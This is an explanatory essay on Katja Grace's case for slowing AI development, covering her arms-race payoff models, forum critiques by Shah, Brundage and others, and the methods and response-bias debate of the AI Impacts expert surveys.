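Grace's more realistic game falls between these two. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which both players lose 10. Otherwise the arms-race payoffs apply. A lone builder can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1, or 9 − 20*p*, compared with 0 for abstaining. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and abstaining is worth −10, since the abstainer loses 10 either to the disaster or to the rival.

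| Chance of disaster | Building if the other abstains (abstaining gives 0) | Building if the other builds (abstaining gives −10) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | Always build |
| 10% | 7 | −2 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | Copy the other player |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | Never build |

Grace worked out the 50 per cent case. Her payoffs imply that a player should always build if *p* is below 0.45, copy the other player if it is between 0.45 and 0.9, and never build if it is above 0.9. She warned that "all these parameters are made up", and that human extinction is not ten times as bad as the cost of developing powerful AI.

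The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Grace cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, which produces an arms race under her payoffs. But her game also treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below about 8 per cent. The upper threshold stays at 90 per cent, because once one player builds, the other faces the same risk of extinction whether it builds or not. Assigning a greater loss to extinction therefore widens the range in which each player should copy the other. In that range, neither player has a reason to build if each trusts the other to abstain, so talk of an inevitable race could help start one.

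Grace's friends argued that even a small chance of surviving a race might make it worth running if a rival would build AI anyway and do something worse with the future. To explore this argument, Grace made a spreadsheet in which each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and some of its safety work also helps the other player.

In one of Grace's examples, the best choice is to work entirely on safety and lose the race, even though the conditions appear to favour racing. Misaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival has somewhat worse judgement and puts everything into capabilities. A player who also ignores safety has a 50 per cent chance of winning, while one who works only on safety has none. But half the benefit of that safety work passes to the rival, and a win by a rival that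 is halfway to safe is better than a win by a player who has done no safety work. Grace thought that her models were probably not very good, but that they were better than the intuitions behind arms-race arguments.

Katja Grace took the argument to a wider public in May 2023 with a TIME article called "AI Is Not an Arms Race". It compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person might sprint for fear that somebody else will. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she discussed past cases of restraint and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

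### What readers answered

Rohin Shah, whom Grace had thanked for discussing the post, gave two reasons against slowing down. An EA Forum commenter, Sharmake, copied them from LessWrong to the thread under Grace's own post. The first was that a slowdown creates an overhang, a stock of better chips and algorithms that nobody has fully used. When work on the most powerful systems resumes, developers can use all of it at once, so progress is more abrupt and a misaligned AI can take over more easily. The second was that restrictions tend to fall on the most careful developers. If the public demands limits on "AGI companies", the limits may bind the companies with safety teams and miss those that say they are only building powerful tools.

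Grace had mentioned several overhang-type arguments and thought they could "basically all go either way". How strong this one is depends on what a slowdown restricts. Limiting chip production leaves less hardware to accumulate, whereas pausing the training of large models lets it build up. Shah's point about careful developers is harder for her to answer. She had argued that ignorant regulation would work well enough, because clumsy rules usually slow everything in the area. But in Shah's example the rules slow only some developers, which could be worse than no rules.

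Shah also had a more personal reason, which was that his time was limited and he thought he would do more good by working on alignment. That is compatible with Grace's view that some people should pursue a slowdown. Sharmake accepted most of Grace's individual arguments but slightly opposed slowing AI, and wanted to know how popular a slowdown would be, what the US government wanted, and how hard AI companies would lobby against it.

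A LessWrong commenter wanted to prepare for a later slowdown instead of starting one immediately. They guessed that an extra year with advanced systems to study might be ten times as useful to safety researchers as an extra year in 2022. They also expected governments and companies to be more willing to slow down after seeing clear demonstrations of danger. The commenter acknowledged that some theoretical work needs many years in sequence however good the systems are. The proposal depends on a warning arriving in time and on people still being able to stop.

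Miles Brundage, who then led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the title in a comment on Peter Hartree's linkpost, the earlier of the two EA Forum threads on Grace's essay. He agreed with many of the specific points but thought that the measures had little in common and that some would not slow AI, by which he meant reducing the rate at which its capabilities improve. He also wrote that many of Grace's arguments were really about whether AI policy in general could work.

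He had found a gap in Grace's argument. Her games are about whether to build AI, but several of her measures, such as agreed precautions, could leave the pace of building almost unchanged, so a reader can accept them without accepting her case against racing.

Another reader asked Brundage whether releasing fewer products would slow research by cutting the money available for it. He replied that chips had become cheaper mainly for other reasons, including video games, and that companies such as Google treated AI research as a long-term investment. He added that this might change as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned more of its revenue from data centres. Nvidia now earns most of its revenue from them, so the reader's suggestion has become more plausible.

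Three days after Hartree's linkpost, the moderator Lizka curated Grace's own copy and listed the passages that had stood out to her. She praised the list of restrained technologies and thought more people should read the list of practical ways to slow AI. She found the spreadsheet example really useful, and the argument that calling caution a betrayal makes it look more hostile was new to her. She also liked Grace's complaint about people who discuss what "we" should do without saying who "we" are.

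Lizka singled out Grace's claim that it is not very hard to convince people of the danger, because she saw it as a real crux. Grace had based the claim on surveys and on conversations with strangers, including a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago. The post had moved another EA Forum reader away from Alexander's position, but his experience was the opposite of Grace's. His friends and family thought he was crazy whenever he raised the subject.

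On LessWrong, one commenter doubted that public worry would be enough to slow AI, since stronger feeling about climate change and nuclear war had not ended fossil fuels or nuclear arsenals. Another pointed out that opponents had slowed genetically modified crops, even though opposition to the crops was weaker than opposition to fossil fuels. One possible reason for the difference is that the world already depended on fossil fuels when people began to object to them. If so, earlier opposition to AI would have more effect.

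### The verdict a year later

"Let's think about slowing down AI" came fourth in LessWrong's review of 2022 (number 3 in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, which counts from zero). Only two posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a reply to him by Paul Christiano ranked higher. Of the 5,330 posts published on LessWrong that year, 168 reached the final vote, in which 333 people voted. "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" came eighteenth.

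The most substantial review came from someone who had read a draft about a year and a half earlier and had been very hesitant about its strategy. They ranked the post among the most important of 2022 and guessed that it had been very influential. Around the time the post appeared, the reviewer and many others had begun to treat slowing AI as a goal. The review is useful testimony that strategy changed, but weak evidence that the post caused the change. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the post, and the open letter calling for a pause followed in March 2023.

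The same reviewer disliked how people had tried to slow AI, and felt that their campaigns had become much more rhetorical. Many relied on concerns about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation or damage to romantic relationships. The reviewer thought that accepting such arguments would mean opposing a large share of all technological progress, which had been the main source of humanity's success. The reviewer was tempted to ally with people who had those concerns and cared little about extinction, and thought such alliances were probably worthwhile, but found it hard to be in one without absorbing the allies' beliefs.

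Grace had made this outcome easier to accept when she wrote that public opposition can slow a technology even if the opponents don't understand it. She was probably right, but the reviewer worried about the harm to honest debate, which Grace had not taken into account.

Another reviewer recalled telling Yudkowsky in 2021 that it would help if dangerous research were embarrassing. Yudkowsky replied that human psychology does not work that way. The reviewer had come to disagree, because genetic engineering of people is embarrassing in our society but could easily have been exciting in another.

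### Technologies that people did not pursue

AI Impacts also studied cases of restraint in more detail in its "technological temptations" project. Grace had ended her list of restrained technologies by pointing to a separate page that might collect more of them in future. The collection was at least planned when the post appeared, so forum replies cannot have prompted it, although the detailed results came later.

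Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Rick Korzekwa summarised the lessons in April 2023. In each case, hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars were at stake, but it was unclear how much any one party could have kept. Social norms had created strong disincentives, especially when enforceable regulation backed them. Scientists seemed to have unusual influence while a technology was young. Limiting a technology's use could also slow its long-term development, because costs fall more slowly when people build less of it.

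These cases apply to AI only to a limited extent because of the finding about who keeps the value. A cooler climate or an earlier vaccine benefits almost everyone, so no single company gives up large profits when the world goes without it. AI companies can sell what they build, so they are more tempted to build it. The finding about deployment is more encouraging for Grace's side, and it conflicts with Brundage's view in 2022 that limits on releasing AI systems would do little to slow research.

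### Slowing down as a public subject

In 2022 Grace agreed with another LessWrong user that slowing AI had been close to a taboo subject. By late 2026 the leaders of AI companies were discussing it openly. In between, models became much more capable and there were several years of public argument, and there is no evidence that the post led to these discussions.

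## Questions about the surveys of AI researchers

Grace had led the survey that produced the extinction estimate she cited in her case for slowing down. AI Impacts ran this survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues to estimate when machines will match human abilities and how good or bad the consequences will be. Most questions stay the same, so readers can compare the rounds.

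Grace (2022) announced the 2022 results in a blog post on 4 August, and the LessWrong copy drew 33 comments. Zach Stein-Perlman linked to the announcement on the EA Forum the same day in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). The 2023 results followed in January 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported them in full, and *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented six of the findings for forum readers.

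| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who received invitations | A random half of the 2021 authors at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | All 2022 authors with a findable address at six venues, including those two |
| Answers | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can take over every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
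| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Respondents who put that chance at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |

Respondents to the question about outcomes divided 100 per cent among five possibilities, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A median of 5 per cent means that at least half gave the worst possibility a 5 per cent chance or more, though in 2022 a quarter gave it zero.

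Grace later found "extremely bad" ambiguous, so in 2022 she added two questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median probability was 5 per cent when the question gave the cause as future AI advances in general, but 10 per cent when it gave the cause as people's inability to control advanced AI. This is odd, because the outcome cannot be more likely from one specific cause than from all causes together. Grace suggested that the difference might be due to chance in which respondents got which question. The 2023 survey had several times as many respondents and produced the same medians, so chance now looks like a poor explanation. A LessWrong reader had suggested instead that few researchers had ever considered whether a very capable AI might be hard to control. If so, the wording of the question about control may have given them the idea.

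### Two wordings, two dates

The two dates in the table for human-level AI come from different groups of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

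Each person gave three years, each with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50 per cent. That year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. But an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do all or nearly all jobs.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap of almost 70 years between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation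 seem harder. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

A smaller change in how the questions were asked also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers implied an even chance in 17 years, and the second group's implied an even chance in 34 years. AI Impacts gives both methods equal weight because it does not know which is more accurate.

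Anyone who quotes only 2047 is giving the earlier of two forecasts, the one for tasks. In 2022, Grace called her own headline date biased because it left out the question about occupations. The direction of change is more reliable than either date. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for occupations moved 48 years earlier, although the questions were worded the same.

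### Who chose to answer

The main objection on the forums was that researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. A larger sample reduces random error but not this kind of bias, so having 700 respondents would not make the bias small, contrary to what one EA Forum reader thought.

A commenter called lilly made the case at most length under Grace's 2024 post, arguing that many AI researchers do not seem very concerned about risk and may never have opened the survey. Leading medical journals generally want a response rate above 60 per cent. A computer science professor had told lilly that the results did not match the level of concern among colleagues. The objection spread beyond the forums when Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view.

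Grace had answered a similar question under an earlier post, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023), and also replied to lilly. She pointed out that the invitations described the topic only in general terms, in 2023 as "the future of AI progress". This makes it hard for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction, although some could have recognised Grace's name or followed the links to earlier surveys.

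In October 2025 she gave further figures in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. In 2023, 95 per cent of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, and only about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. So few people left because of the questions themselves. The figures also imply that more than four-fifths of those invited never looked at a question, and the low dropout rate is only indirect evidence about those people.

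Some readers were also suspicious of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) logo, because MIRI is known for its concern about AI risk. In 2022 a member of the survey team told one of them that there was no good way to measure the logo's effect. But Grace later reported that she had sent invitations that year with different combinations of logos, or none, and that each version had a response rate of 8 or 9 per cent before the reminders. She warned that this was not a careful experiment, and similar response rates also do not prove that the same kinds of people responded.

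She also replied that the 2016 respondents were demographically very similar to a random sample of non-respondents. That is reassuring about the traits the team could look up, but two researchers with the same job and background can hold opposite views about AI. When the team repeated the comparison in 2023, it found differences. People with first degrees from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave earlier dates and higher risks, so their underrepresentation would make the survey understate concern. Women were also less likely to respond, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes in both directions.

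Grace also noted that most participants in 2022 were offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. She hoped that money would be a stronger motive than the wish to express an opinion, but doubted that it had changed the response rate much. In a pilot in October 2023, however, people who were offered $50 responded substantially more often than people who were not, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The payment reduced the potential for bias, but 85 per cent of the people invited still did not take part.

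lilly proposed inviting about 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. Grace's reply is a reason to doubt that doubling the payment would fix the response rate, but it is not evidence about whether the people who did answer were unusually worried. In the FAQ, Grace still listed paying some people much more than $50 as a way to estimate the remaining bias.

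Her best evidence was that respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject. AI safety enthusiasts therefore did not produce the 5 per cent median. This comparison is less useful for ruling out the opposite bias, in which dismissive researchers don't take the survey.

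Another commenter in the 2024 thread tried to work out how large the bias would have to be. Roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10 per cent or more. For the true share to be only 20 per cent, these people would have to be nearly three times as likely to answer as everyone else. The commenter found that implausible, because response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most. A difference of that size would put the true share at about 31 per cent.

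Response bias could shift the median more easily. In 2023, 57.8 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If researchers with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as others, the median among everyone invited would fall below 5 per cent. There is no evidence of a bias that large, and the vague invitations make it less likely. But the survey is much better evidence that a substantial minority of AI researchers see a serious risk than it is for any exact median. LessWrong readers made a related complaint about the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because the survey had found this only among those who answered.

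### Checking the forecasts

A representative sample can still forecast badly. In March 2023 Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 respondents' predictions about specific AI tasks and judged that they had done fairly well. That is limited evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, which are much longer-range. Some later predictions about specific tasks have failed badly. Respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI had done both by November 2026.

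In December 2024, Ben Weinstein-Raun, a co-author of the 2023 paper, used the AI Impacts blog to announce a reanalysis of the survey data, with new charts and open code. AI Impacts published the underlying report, in which Tom Adamczewski examined how to analyse survey forecasts. With the code, anyone can test how much the forecast dates depend on choices such as the shape of the curve fitted to each person's answers. The code cannot resolve inconsistent answers or recover the views of people who did not reply.

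Readers had already used the 2022 data, which AI Impacts put online. In the LessWrong thread, gwern brought up a supposed law that people always predict human-level AI will arrive safely after their own retirement. The commenter aog checked the data and found almost no relation between researchers' years in the field and the dates they gave.

Grace wrote the FAQ to clear up misunderstandings before the 2024 results came out. She addressed the worry that people who say 5 per cent may mean something far smaller. In one study she discussed, people gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replied that someone who had a tiny probability in mind but felt obliged to give a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She conceded that experts' forecasts are unreliable, that some bias probably remains, and that many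 respondents may have been thinking of disasters other than literal extinction.

AI Impacts wrote the FAQ in response to criticism, but it has given other reasons for the design changes it has explained. It decided to pay everyone because of the pilot, the extinction questions came from Grace's own doubts about an ambiguous phrase, and it used paired wordings because wording had large effects in earlier rounds. In August 2022 an EA Forum commenter recommended comparing respondents with non-respondents. The team did so in 2023, but it had already done the same in 2016. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people who declined to explain why. The link fits what critics had asked for, but Grace did not credit them with the idea. Only twelve people used it to give their reasons, and two of them included the likely consequences of such research.

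She did credit Nathan Young with suggesting the charts in her March 2023 post, which showed every respondent's answer instead of only the median. lilly had complained that the preprint left the response rate and possible bias until late in the text. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, who published the journal version under the same title in October 2025, mention their checks for bias near the start of the abstract, whereas the preprint's abstract had not mentioned them. The reason for this change is not stated, and it could equally have been lilly's complaint or a request from the journal's reviewers.

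### Newer answers

Grace said in October 2025 that the 2024 results were coming soon, and they had appeared by November 2026, when the answers were about two years old. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes them in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again.

Researchers' opinions on the pace of AI may also have changed. In 2023, about 35 per cent of respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Differences in the questions or in who was invited could account for part of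 the change.

For current timelines, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a better guide than the old medians. Its panel includes experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers) and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. In April and May 2026, the panel estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are close to the 2023 survey's 2047, but the milestone excludes physical work, and the dates are conditional on AI reaching it this century.
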